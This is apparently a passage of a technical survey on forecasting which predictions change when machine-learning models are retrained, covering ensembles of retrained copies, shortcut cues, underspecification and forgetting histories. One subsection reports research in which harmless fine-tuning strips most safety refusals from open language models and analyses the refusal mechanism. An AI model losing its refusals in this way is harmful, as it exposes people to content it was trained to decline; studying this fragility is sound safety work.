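Prastalo and Jablonka also tested whether disagreement identifies which predictions change. They trained ten copies and ranked the test items by how many of the 45 pairs of copies disagreed on them. The top 30% of items accounted for 58% to 100% of all changes, depending on the dataset. Because the ranking and the changes came from the same ten copies, these figures are the best any ranking could achieve. With just one extra retraining, the top 30% accounted for 48% to 83% of changes, compared with 30% for a random order. Both sets of figures count changes in either direction.

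The paper reports that disagreement also predicts the changes better than predictive entropy, a measure of how evenly a single model spreads its probability over the possible answers. The tenth of items with the highest disagreement accounted for 25% to 60% of changes, while the tenth with the highest entropy accounted for 21% to 47%.

One extra retraining probably can't achieve this, although the paper describes the comparison that way. Ten copies can split at most five against five, which makes 25 of the 45 pairs disagree. On MOF-thermal, the top tenth of items can therefore account for at most 25.5% of the changes. The reported figure is 24.6%, close to that maximum, so the ranking probably used all ten copies. Entropy reached 21.1% on the same dataset without any retraining. One extra copy may still be better than entropy, but we can't conclude that from these numbers.

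Watson-Daniels and colleagues tested a more realistic forecast, in which the copies are trained before the data update. They trained near-equal copies of a model, marked the test items on which the copies disagreed, and checked how many of the predictions that changed after an update were on those items. In a small update, the old model was trained on 95% of the data and the new one on all of it. In a large update, the old model was trained on only half.

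For ordinary networks on the Adult income dataset, the copies disagreed on 4.7% of test items. These included 73% of the items that changed in the small update and 58% of those that changed in the large one. On a credit dataset, the figures were 85% and 47%. The short list of items on which copies disagreed therefore included most of the changes from the small update, but left out around half of those from the large one.

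Results for a third dataset, of mortgage applications, are harder to interpret. The reported overlap for the large update is 68%, but an overlap above about 50% should be impossible because the copies disagreed on only half as many items as the update changed. The study also counts changes to right and wrong answers together.

### Why the copies need different data

The cheapest copies to set up use the same data and different seeds, but these can miss much of the variation that new data will cause. Suppose an item's score varies between training runs with a variance of $V_{\text{data}}$ due to the sample of data and $V_{\text{seed}}$ due to the seed. Averaging $K$ models that share one sample gives a variance of

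$$V_{\text{data}} + \frac{V_{\text{seed}}}{K}$$

while averaging $K$ models with a separate sample each gives

$$\frac{V_{\text{data}} + V_{\text{seed}}}{K}$$

If the training data contributes 0.8 of a total variance of 1 and the seed contributes 0.2, averaging five models lowers the variance to 0.84 when the models differ only in seed, and to 0.20 when each also has an independently drawn training set.

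The chemistry results fit this pattern. Averaging five networks trained on the same data with different seeds changed churn by less than a point on eight of the nine datasets and lowered it by 4.6 points on the ninth, MOF-thermal. Averaging five networks trained on different bootstrap samples lowered churn by 4.0 to 10.5 points on every dataset.

For the CIFAR-10 networks, by contrast, changing only the starting weights produced nearly as much disagreement as changing all the images. The chemistry datasets are much smaller, with 304 to 4,658 training examples, so each new sample may make more difference.

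Copies trained on the same data can still help find answers at risk of flipping, as the results on Adult show. An answer that is close to a tie is likely to be sensitive to both the seed and the data, so disagreement between copies that differ in one can reveal sensitivity to the other. But a developer who plans to change the data should also vary the data between copies. The same caution applies to local stability, a substitute that takes less compute, because Hamman and colleagues tested it only against copies with different seeds.

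### Self-consistency and abstention

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, turned disagreement into a score for each item. Self-consistency is the chance that two copies trained on different samples give the same answer. If $B_0$ copies choose one class and $B_1$ choose the other, with $B$ copies in total, the estimate is

$$\widehat{SC} = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

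Cooper and colleagues typically trained 101 models, each on a different bootstrap sample. If 91 models predict one label and 10 predict the other, self-consistency is 0.82. A split of 51 to 50 gives 0.495, which is no better than chance. On COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, about half of the test cases scored below 0.7. Nearly a quarter scored close to 0.5, which means that the predictions for those defendants depended almost entirely on which sample of the data the model was trained on.

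Their remedy is to take a majority vote of the copies and give no answer when self-consistency is below a threshold. Their threshold of 0.75 requires at least 87 of the 101 copies to agree. On an older version of Adult, single models were wrong 17% of the time. The vote was wrong on about 8% of the cases it answered and would have been wrong on close to 40% of the rest.

This can require withholding many answers, including almost half on COMPAS. Cooper and colleagues therefore also tried a version in which each of the 101 voters combines models trained on resampled data. These voters agree more often, so this version withholds fewer answers, but its error rate on the older Adult data was 14% instead of 8%.

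Withholding inconsistent answers should reduce flips too, because a large majority of copies agree on the remaining answers. Cooper and colleagues measured errors and fairness, but not flips between successive models.

Self-consistency ignores the answer key, so it predicts negative flips poorly when most retrained copies agree on a wrong answer. Suppose the old model gets an item right but 91 of 101 copies get it wrong. Self-consistency is high, at 0.82, but the next copy has about a 90% chance of getting the item wrong. When an answer key is available, the share of copies that are right is the better score.

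### How many training examples an answer depends on

Retrained copies show how an answer responds to random changes in the data. Two older studies examined the related question of how many particular examples would have to be removed before the answer changed.

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, call the smallest such set the data support of an answer. Trying every possible set is impossible, so they fitted a simple formula to predict the margin on one test image from the training images used:

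$$\text{margin}(S') \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S'} \theta_i$$

Here $S'$ is the set of training images and $\theta_i$ is the contribution of image $i$. To estimate the contributions for CIFAR-10, they trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the 50,000 training images and recorded each network's margins. To find the data support, they removed the images with the largest contributions, retrained a few networks, and estimated how many removals would bring the average margin to zero.

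Two answers with the same margin can depend on very different numbers of training images. Removing ten images eliminates a margin of 2 if those ten contribute 0.2 each, but reduces it by only 0.002 if the margin comes from 10,000 images that contribute 0.0002 each.

Ilyas and colleagues took 300 random test images and estimated the data support of each, which is the smallest number of training images whose removal makes networks misclassify it. For 20% of the test images, the estimate was under 40 training images, or 0.08% of the training set. For about half, it was 250 or fewer. Networks retrained without those training images got the test image wrong, on average, in over 90% of cases. A smaller set might also have worked, so the correct answers may depend on even fewer images.

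An answer with a small data support may still survive ordinary retraining. A bootstrap would leave out about 15 of a given set of 40 images. If each contributed equally, the answer would lose just over a third of its margin and remain correct. Data support is more relevant when developers plan to delete particular material, such as everything from one website. The formula then predicts the loss of margin by adding up the contributions of the deleted examples. For sets of up to 1,280 images, its predictions on CIFAR-10 had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual effects. The formula can't predict the effect of adding new examples, because it has no contributions for them.

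In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) looked for a small set of training examples whose removal would flip a prediction, without training thousands of models. They used influence functions, which estimate from a single trained model how removing an example would change its output. Their method adds up the estimated effects, largest first, until the prediction crosses the threshold between the two classes. It then repeats the calculation within that set of examples to look for a smaller one.

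The method was tested on five text classification tasks. For about 80% of movie reviews but only about 10% of student essays, it found a set of training examples whose removal would reverse the prediction. In one case, removing a single negative review from the training data would have reversed the prediction for a review of a different film, though the two reviews had little in common beyond a few words about sex and drugs.

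When the method found a set of training examples to remove, retraining without them usually flipped the prediction, though less reliably in some tasks. For tweets represented by BERT features, it found a set for 90% of test items, but only 68% of all test items flipped. Sets were usually larger for more confident predictions, but removing relatively few examples would still flip many confident ones. Set size therefore provides some information that confidence does not.

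Yang and colleagues used only logistic regression, a simple model for which influence estimates work well. They also note that it is unclear what a small set implies about an answer's fragility, since several different sets might each flip it. Neither study examined a large language model or tested whether answers with small data support flip more often in later updates.

### The cost for large language models

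The CIFAR-10 networks took 17 seconds each to train on one Nvidia A100, so training all 300,000 took the equivalent of 59 days on one A100. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens takes about $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ calculations, by the common estimate of six calculations per weight for each training token. An A100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need more than 400 years to train one copy.

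Repeated pretraining is therefore realistic only for small language models. Repeating only fine-tuning takes much less compute. Hamman and colleagues did this with 40 copies of T0, all starting from the same pretrained weights. Comparing such copies can show which answers depend on chance during fine-tuning, but not which would stay the same after a new pretraining run.

If the planned update is a fine-tuning run, developers can train a few trial copies on the new data. These copies would show both random variation and any consistent shift toward new answers, whereas reruns on the old data can show only the random variation. This comes close to testing the new model rather than predicting its behavior, but developers can still change the data before they commit to a final version.

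Flips are hardest to predict when the new version has different data and a different architecture, because copies trained with the old recipe show only how much the answers vary under that recipe. Even if ten retrained copies of Qwen2.5 had all answered "blue whale", Qwen3 could still have switched to "howler monkey".

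## Reliance on shallow cues

A model can be right for a reason that doesn't hold in general. Its answer may have a wide margin and still depend on something the next training set could change. Researchers have studied this closely in natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning the hypothesis must be true if the premise is.

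*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives a simple example. The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge." A model could work this out from the grammar, but it could also answer "entails" because every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. This shortcut fails if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge," which contains the same words but does not entail the hypothesis.

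Word overlap is a shallow cue that usually gives the right answer in ordinary training data. In MNLI, which has about 393,000 training pairs, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 cases where overlap pointed to the right answer and only 261 where it pointed to the wrong one. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care." A model can get these 133 right with another shortcut, treating such a negation as a sign of contradiction.

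The HANS dataset tests whether models rely on word overlap instead of grammar. It has 30,000 sentence pairs in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of them, so a model that always answers "entails" scores 50%. BERT got 84% of ordinary MNLI pairs right. On HANS, BERT and three other models were nearly always right when overlap gave the correct answer, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% when it didn't.

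Testers can use pairs like these to measure a model's reliance on a cue before retraining. They take an item the model gets right, edit it so that the correct answer changes but the cue stays, and ask again. If the model repeats its first answer, the cue probably produced both. This method only works for cues that someone already suspects.

### When training leaves the choice open

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. Such models can behave very differently on other data. A different problem arises when the data clearly favor the wrong feature. In one set of skin photographs, for example, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they thought were cancerous, so any model that fits those photographs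 well will use the ink. Retrained models should then share this fault, whereas models from an underspecified procedure can each have a different one.

Ordinary tests miss a model's reliance on a cue when the cue points to the correct answer. Suppose the grammar adds $r$ to the margin of the correct answer, and the cue adds $c$ when it is right and subtracts $c$ when it is wrong. One run learns $r = 1.0$ and $c = 1.2$, and another learns $r = 1.2$ and $c = 1.0$. When the cue is right, both runs have a margin of 2.2. When it is wrong, the first run has a margin of −0.2 and fails, while the second has a margin of 0.2 and succeeds. Training on data with few such conflicts does little to favor one solution over the other.

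McCoy, Min and Linzen ran the best-known experiment on this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier.

| Test items | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS word-overlap pairs, cue right | 93% | 96% | 98% |
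| HANS word-overlap pairs, cue wrong | 5% | 28% | 55% |

On pairs that simply swap subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

These figures put limits on the number of negative flips. Two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the MNLI pairs on average, so a rerun flips at most about 4% of the correct answers. The limit is also about 4% for the HANS pairs where overlap is right. Where overlap is wrong, the averages and spreads for the five sentence types imply that a rerun flips between 26% and 63% of the correct answers. (The lower figure assumes that the runs' scores roughly follow bell curves.)

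D'Amour and colleagues extended the experiment to pretraining. They pretrained five copies of BERT-large with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI, but their HANS scores varied much more and depended on both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.07, so MNLI scores would be almost useless for choosing a model that handles the grammar.

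They also found that models with nearly the same accuracy relied on gender stereotypes to different degrees. On a test of which person a pronoun refers to, the models' accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. But the correlation between their gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

The runs may settle on separate solutions rather than points along a continuum. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up study that divided the 100 BERT models into those that used grammar and those that relied on overlap. This division almost exactly matched a division by basin in the loss landscape, which gives the training error for every setting of the weights. Basins are regions of low error separated by regions of higher error.

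BERT is small and old, but recent work with other models shows a similar pattern. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, changing only the seed. They then taught each model to calculate angles between cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The median model got 89% of new examples of this kind right. On examples that mixed the two groups, the models' best accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%.

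Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model fits its training text, barely helped to identify the models that generalized best. Only 2 of the best 15 were among the 27 with the lowest loss. Ranking the models by a simple probe of their internal maps of the cities worked better, placing 7 of those 15 in the top tenth. Someone could run this probe before fine-tuning, but only if they can inspect the model's internal values and know what a good map would look like. For most models, the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed.

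### When new data break the cue

Retraining can also flip an answer by changing how well a cue predicts the label in the training data. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, adding 30,000 pairs similar to those in HANS to the training data greatly improved BERT's performance on HANS, while its accuracy on MNLI hardly changed, going from 84.1% to 84.4%.

In another version of the experiment, McCoy and colleagues left out some kinds of pairs, including passives that entail the hypothesis, such as "the judge paid by the actor", but kept passives that don't entail it. The retrained BERT got 0% of the entailing passives right, although all 100 ordinary BERT runs had scored at least 99% on them. The model probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means there is no entailment. Neither the old model's accuracy nor its agreement with other seeds would have predicted this failure.

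A gentler correction causes smaller losses. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT on all of MNLI, then again on about 63,000 MNLI examples that a much simpler model had forgotten or never learned. Entailing pairs share more words than other pairs in MNLI as a whole, but fewer in this subset. The extra training raised accuracy on HANS from 62.9% to 70.5% and lowered it on MNLI from 84.4% to 83.1%, so at least 1.3% of the MNLI items flipped from right to wrong. Extra training on the same number of randomly chosen examples had almost no effect on either score, which suggests that the content of the examples mattered more than the additional training.

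New data can also flip correct answers that did not depend on a cue, by teaching the model to rely on that cue. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, laid textures over photographs of ten kinds of object. They first trained image models on pictures in which the texture was unrelated to the object. These models mostly ignored the texture, and got 30.5% of images right when it pointed to a different object. After one pass through new images in which the texture was a reliable guide, accuracy on these conflicting images fell to 4.7%, so at least 84% of the correct answers had flipped. After 48 passes, no correct answers were left.

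### Stable shortcuts

A shallow cue can also make an answer very stable. In the 100 BERT runs, accuracy never fell below 93% on any of the three main groups of HANS items for which the cue was right. The correct answers that varied between runs were those that required the model to override the cue. If developers retrain on similar data, an answer that agrees with an easy cue will therefore probably be more stable than one that goes against it.

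Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, show how the data determine this stability. They trained small language models to turn statements into questions. The grammatical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so the question for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" begins with "Does." A shortcut that moves the first auxiliary verb begins it with "Doesn't." The rule and the shortcut give the same answer on all the training questions.

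The models also had to copy other statements, and the rule they learned depended on the structure of those statements. When none of the statements had a clause in the middle, as the unicorn sentence does, the models failed to learn the grammatical rule on all 50 seeds. When all of them had one, the models learned the rule on most seeds. With mixtures of the two kinds, results varied by seed. Runs that stabilized scored either 100% or 0% on questions that distinguish the rules, while the scores of other runs swung back and forth during training. Accuracy on ordinary questions was stable throughout.

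Reliance on a cue therefore indicates risk only in combination with the planned training data:

| Planned data | Correct answers the cue supports | Correct answers that go against the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the old data | Usually stable | May flip between seeds |
| Contradict the cue | May flip | Usually safer |
| Make the cue more reliable | Usually stable | Likely to flip |

None of these studies tested whether reliance on a cue predicts individual flips once the old model's confidence is known. The table also assumes that developers know how a cue relates to the answers in their new data. They can easily measure that relationship for word overlap, but it is much harder to measure for a cue nobody has noticed.

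### The refusal mechanism

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can undo this even if its examples are harmless. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that refusals are fragile because they depend on a thin mechanism near the model's output. On this view, the model recognizes harmful content in its earlier layers, and safety training mainly teaches the last layers to turn that recognition into a refusal. Fine-tuning can disturb this last step while leaving the recognition intact.

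Guo and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Before fine-tuning, the models refused at least 92% of the harmful requests in the test. Brief fine-tuning on harmless material removed between 60% and 86% of those refusals. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 14 to 16 points for Llama and by 3 to 5 points for Qwen.

Models that reliably refused harmful requests before retraining did not necessarily keep refusing them afterward. Some versions with extra safety training initially refused every harmful request in the test, yet they too lost most of their refusals. One of them lost more than the version without the extra training.

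Guo and colleagues looked for the lost refusals by measuring how strongly each layer favored words that begin a refusal over words that begin a compliant answer. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew in the later layers, but the signal for complying grew larger. Training the briefly fine-tuned models on as few as ten examples of refusals brought the failure rate back to zero, mostly without much harm to other skills. Both results fit the idea that the models still recognized the requests as harmful.

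Other evidence is weaker. Copying the final layer's values from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. But those values almost completely determine the next word, so copying them would restore nearly any behavior, wherever the damage was. Starting the reply with an apology also brought back many refusals, but an apology makes a refusal likely for almost any request.

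The study did not cover much larger models or other kinds of safety training, so the explanation may not apply to them. If the explanation is right, the margin between refusing and complying could be a better warning than the refusal rate, because the margin can shrink while the model still refuses everything. Guo and colleagues used this margin to explain the losses after they happened and did not test whether it predicts which refusals will be lost.

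### Kinds of behavior

Fine-tuning can change several behaviors, including refusals, without much effect on knowledge. *CapTrack* divides behavior into three groups: what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it carries out instructions. It covers seven models with up to 80 billion parameters, fine-tuned on legal and medical material. Default behaviors and robustness changed most, especially in languages other than English. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro but 16.4% lower on the multilingual tests.

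The table shows changes relative to the original models after instruction fine-tuning on legal data, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

| Behavior | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of answers | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of lists, tables and other formatting | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |
| Following explicit instructions | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |

One plausible reason is that every training example has a length and a style, so all of them can shift these habits in the same direction, while only a few examples are relevant to any particular fact.

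However, the percentages measure different kinds of loss. An answer that is 36% shorter may be just as correct, and some users would prefer it. A 13.5% drop in following instructions is more clearly harmful. So although default behaviors were found to change most, they may not account for the most negative flips.

Under matched conditions, preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, lowered the scores by less than 3% on average, while instruction fine-tuning lowered them by 12.7%. Replacing the legal data with general data did not consistently help, and larger models were not consistently more stable.

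*CapTrack* also found that fine-tuning can make models refuse more. After instruction fine-tuning, Gemma's willingness to attempt tasks with missing details fell by 54.9% and Llama's by 17.5%. Fine-tuning can remove refusals from one kind of request and add them to another, so it is too simple to call refusals fragile.

### A shared order of failure

If some capabilities always failed before others, developers could measure the order once and use it to decide what to test first. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) looked for such an order by damaging eight language models. They used four kinds of random damage, such as adding noise to the weights, and three compression methods. The models answered questions from 16 tasks in four formats.

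Raw accuracy is a poor basis for comparing these tasks, because guessing alone gets 25% on a test with four options and close to nothing on one with written answers. They therefore measured the share of above-chance accuracy that remained after damage:

$$\frac{a_{\text{damaged}} - a_{\text{chance}}}{a_{\text{intact}} - a_{\text{chance}}}$$

A model whose accuracy falls from 85% to 55% on a four-option test has lost half of its above-chance accuracy. The same fall on a test with written answers is a loss of only 35%.

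Wang and Bagci recalculated 13 published rankings of which tasks are most fragile. When they corrected for chance or compared tasks in the same format, the differences shrank, disappeared or reversed in nine of the rankings. In one study of longer inputs, for example, a Mistral model lost 34 points on GSM8K and 20 on MMLU, but after correction the loss was 48% for GSM8K and 70% for MMLU.

With the correction, short-answer tasks failed in a similar order under different kinds of damage. Within a single model, the median correlation between orders was 0.90 for two kinds of random damage and 0.875 for random damage and compression. The order was also similar across models, except under the quantization method GPTQ, where the median correlation between models was about 0.1. The pattern did not hold reliably for long answers such as code or step-by-step reasoning.

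Tasks with small average margins failed earlier, and the margin explained a median of 63% of the differences between tasks. Among answer formats, choosing from a list was the most robust, followed by writing the answer, putting it in a JSON template, and writing it twice. At typical failure rates, a model that keeps 80% of its above-chance accuracy when choosing would keep about 72% when writing the answer, 57% in JSON and 17% when writing it twice. Most errors in the write-twice format were failures to follow the template, and most of those outputs still contained the correct answer.

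Margins were much less useful for individual facts. Wang and Bagci tested which capitals and science facts survived compression, and a fact's margin before compression had a correlation of only about 0.1 with its survival, possibly because the margin compared the correct answer with just a few listed alternatives. Whether a fact survived random damage predicted its survival of compression much better, with median correlations of 0.58 to 0.71. Developers could run the same random-damage test on an old model before retraining it, although the study did not include retraining.

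The order may not carry over to retraining, which pushes a model toward particular outputs. On the multilingual tests in *CapTrack*, for example, instruction fine-tuning reduced Llama's performance by up to 29.4% but left Gemma's largely unaffected.

Correcting for chance is also useful for fine-tuning. In the refusal study, Llama's drop of 14 to 16 points on MMLU amounts to 31% to 42% of its above-chance accuracy, so its knowledge suffered more than the raw scores suggest. For Qwen, the corrected loss is 6% to 10%. Both models still lost a larger share of their refusals, at least 60%. Comparing written replies with multiple-choice answers could explain some of the remaining gap, but probably not most of it, because scores on a test of written answers about news articles fell by only 14% for Llama and 4% for Qwen.

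## Forgetting during training as a warning

A margin describes an answer at one moment, so two answers can have equal margins in the finished model even if the model got one right from early on and repeatedly forgot and relearned the other. Developers who log which items a model gets right during training can see this difference and ask whether the answers it forgot before are the ones it will get wrong after retraining.

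### Forgetting events

*An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) defines a forgetting event as a change from right to wrong between two consecutive checks of the same training example, and a learning event as the reverse. An example is unforgettable if the model learns it and never gets it wrong again.

Suppose ten checks of one image give these results, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

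| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The model learns the image at check 3 and forgets it at checks 5 and 9, so the image has two forgetting events even though the final answer is right. If the first two 0s were followed by eight 1s, the image would be unforgettable. An image with ten 0s would not count as unforgettable, because the model never learned it.

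The forgetting count depends on how often the image is checked. With only the even-numbered checks, the record would be 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, and this image would seem unforgettable. Toneva and colleagues checked each image only when it came up in training, so their counts are lower bounds.

They trained small networks on three image datasets and counted the images that were unforgettable with all five seeds.

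| Dataset | Unforgettable images | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 55,012 | 91.7% |
| MNIST with the pixels rearranged | 45,181 | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15,628 | 31.3% |

The number of forgetting events per image had an average correlation of 0.89 between seeds. Unusual-looking images had the most events. When Toneva and colleagues gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 images random wrong labels, none of those images was unforgettable.

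The count was first used to shrink training sets. A network trained without the 30% of CIFAR-10 images that had the fewest forgetting events did about as well as one trained on all the images, while removing images at random quickly lowered accuracy.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to retraining. It trained a network alternately on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with no forgetting events and 5,000 with at least one, switching groups every 20 passes. Accuracy on the previously forgotten images fell sharply while the network trained on the others, but accuracy on the never-forgotten images barely fell in the reverse case. An image's forgetting history was therefore associated with how well the network retained it during later training. But the two groups also faced different later training, and training on plain, typical images may do little to help a network classify odd ones. A fairer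 test would compare accuracy on both groups after training on the same new data.

### Dataset cartography

A record of right and wrong answers misses any change that stops short of a flip. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, instead recorded the probability $p_e$ that the model gave the correct label after each pass $e$ through the data. For example $i$ and $E$ passes, they calculated its mean and its standard deviation, which they call variability:

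$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y_i^* \mid x_i), \qquad \hat\sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(p_e(y_i^* \mid x_i) - \hat\mu_i\right)^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the input and $y_i^*$ is its correct label. The paper calls the mean "confidence", but it is always computed for the correct label, even when the model gives another label a higher probability.

Three invented examples with two possible answers show how the measures work over four passes:

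| Probability of the correct label | Mean | Variability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.55, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The model is never wrong on the second example, so it has no forgetting events, but its variability reflects the two times the answer nearly flipped. Swayamdipta and colleagues call examples like the first easy to learn, those with high variability ambiguous, and those like the third hard to learn. In four language datasets, most examples were easy for RoBERTa-large, and many of the hard ones had wrong labels. On WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions, both measures had an average correlation of at least 0.75 between seeds.

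They used the measures to choose training data. A model trained on only the most ambiguous third of WinoGrande scored 87.6% on a separate pronoun test, while one trained on the full set scored 86.0%. They did not test whether ambiguous examples are more likely to flip in the next version of a model.

### Training on a second half of the data

In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) measured forgetting during retraining. They split a dataset into halves A and B and trained a network on A until it got every example right. They then continued training on B alone and checked the examples in A after each pass. An example's second-split forgetting time is the first pass after which the network gets it wrong and never gets it right again.

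This time depends on why an example is difficult. If a picture of a cat is mislabeled "dog", the many correctly labeled cats in half B train the network to call it a cat, so the network forgets the wrong label within a few passes. A rare example, perhaps a hairless cat, resembles almost nothing in B. No image there trains the network directly against its label, so its margin only drifts and the network forgets it slowly. When a kind of image is complicated but common, B contains more correctly labeled examples of it, so the network keeps getting it right.

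Maini and colleagues proved this order for a simplified linear model and observed it in synthetic data. The evidence about rare examples is weaker for real photographs. In a version of CIFAR-100 whose subgroups ranged from 32 to 500 images, forgetting time hardly depended on subgroup size.

The evidence about wrong labels is much stronger. The table gives the AUROC of three scores for finding mislabeled images after Maini and colleagues changed 10% of the labels.

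| Dataset | Number of forgetting events | Average probability of the given label | Second-split forgetting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| MNIST | 0.38 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Forgetting events did badly at identifying mislabeled images, and the values below 0.5 mean that these images tended to have fewer events than correctly labeled ones. Maini and colleagues suspect that networks learn wrong labels so late that little time remains to forget them. The result seems to contradict the earlier finding that mislabeled images are the most forgotten. The findings may differ partly because Toneva and colleagues placed images the network never learned at the top of their ranking. The average probability, which is essentially the cartography mean, did as well as the forgetting time on CIFAR-10 and nearly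 as well on CIFAR-100, without a second round of training.

An apparent negative flip may be a correction if the label is wrong. When Maini and colleagues continued training BERT on the second half of a set of film reviews, the sentences it forgot first included "Lacks depth", which the dataset labels as positive. If a model forgets some answers very quickly, a tester should check their labels before counting the changes as regressions.

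Fast forgetting can also reveal that a model relies on a shallow cue, such as background color. A network that distinguished horses from airplanes soon began to misclassify the airplanes on green backgrounds and the horses on blue ones.

Forgetting times correlated at 0.81 between seeds and 0.63 between architectures. They also depend on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The network can learn B without forgetting anything in A at a very low rate, but may forget almost all of A at a very high one. The score therefore describes how an example responds to a particular kind of update, so a developer would have to choose a second round of training that resembles the planned one.

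### Predicting a different run

A history of forgetting is a useful warning only if the items that were fragile in one run are also fragile in the next. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, tested this with two small pretrained image networks, ResNet-18 and DeiT-Small. They fine-tuned each network ten times with different seeds on about 1,400 scans of the human retina, and did the same with about 5,100 photographs of birds. After every pass, they checked every training image.

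They summarized each image's history with a curve that psychologists have used for human memory. The chance that the network still gets an image right $t$ passes after first learning it is

$$P(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ means faster forgetting. They then ranked the images by $\lambda$ and calculated how well the rankings from different runs agreed.

| Images | Two runs of ResNet-18 | Two runs of DeiT-Small | One run of each |
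|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Birds | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

These rank correlations are well above zero but leave most of the variation unexplained. Squaring them shows that one run's ranking accounts for 13% to 35% of the variation in another's when the architecture is the same, and only 4% to 9% when it differs. Old histories may therefore be least useful for a new version with a new architecture.

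The two architectures agreed more closely on the most fragile images. The reported overlaps imply that 45% of the scans in one network's most-forgotten tenth were also in the other's, compared with 25% for birds and the 10% expected by chance.

A full training history may not be necessary. Each run began with five passes that trained only the last layer, which takes little compute. An image's loss after those passes (the negative log-probability of its correct label) predicted its $\lambda$ in a different run with a rank correlation of 0.29 to 0.43, not far below the agreement between two complete runs.

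The forgetting curve itself did not fit. It describes an image that the network gets right for a while and then gets wrong permanently, but fewer than 1% of the images followed that pattern. Between 55% and 77% had no forgetting events after the network first learned them, and the network relearned nearly all the others. For images with at least one forgetting event, the curve predicted the record no better than the image's average did, and usually slightly worse. Two other curves that can only decrease did hardly any better.

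Among images that were forgotten at least once, the chance of forgetting was 2% to 5% per pass, and the chance of relearning was 47% to 70%. An image with a 5% chance of being forgotten and a 50% chance of being relearned will be wrong after about 9% of passes in the long run. Whether it is wrong in the finished model then depends partly on when training stops. Daga and Ramu conclude that $\lambda$ mainly separates images that the network forgot at least once from those it never forgot, which a simple count of forgetting events would do as well.

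An earlier version of the study reported that forgetting was not reproducible at all. It matched images across seeds by their position in the training list, but each seed had shuffled a different selection of images into that list. Most comparisons were therefore between unrelated images, and the correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.14. Matching the images from the same runs by file name raised the correlations to 0.35 to 0.53.

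Daga and Ramu also used the ranking to decide how often to show the network each image. They showed the most fragile images up to 28 times as often as the least fragile, but none of their sampling methods clearly beat sampling images evenly. With three seeds per method, they could have detected only differences of about four points or more.

All of these scores cover training examples with a recorded history. A new example, such as a user's question, has no such history, so a forecast for it needs some other link to the training data. The studies also measured forgetting on current or former training examples. None tested whether an example's history improves a forecast of negative flips once the current margin is known.

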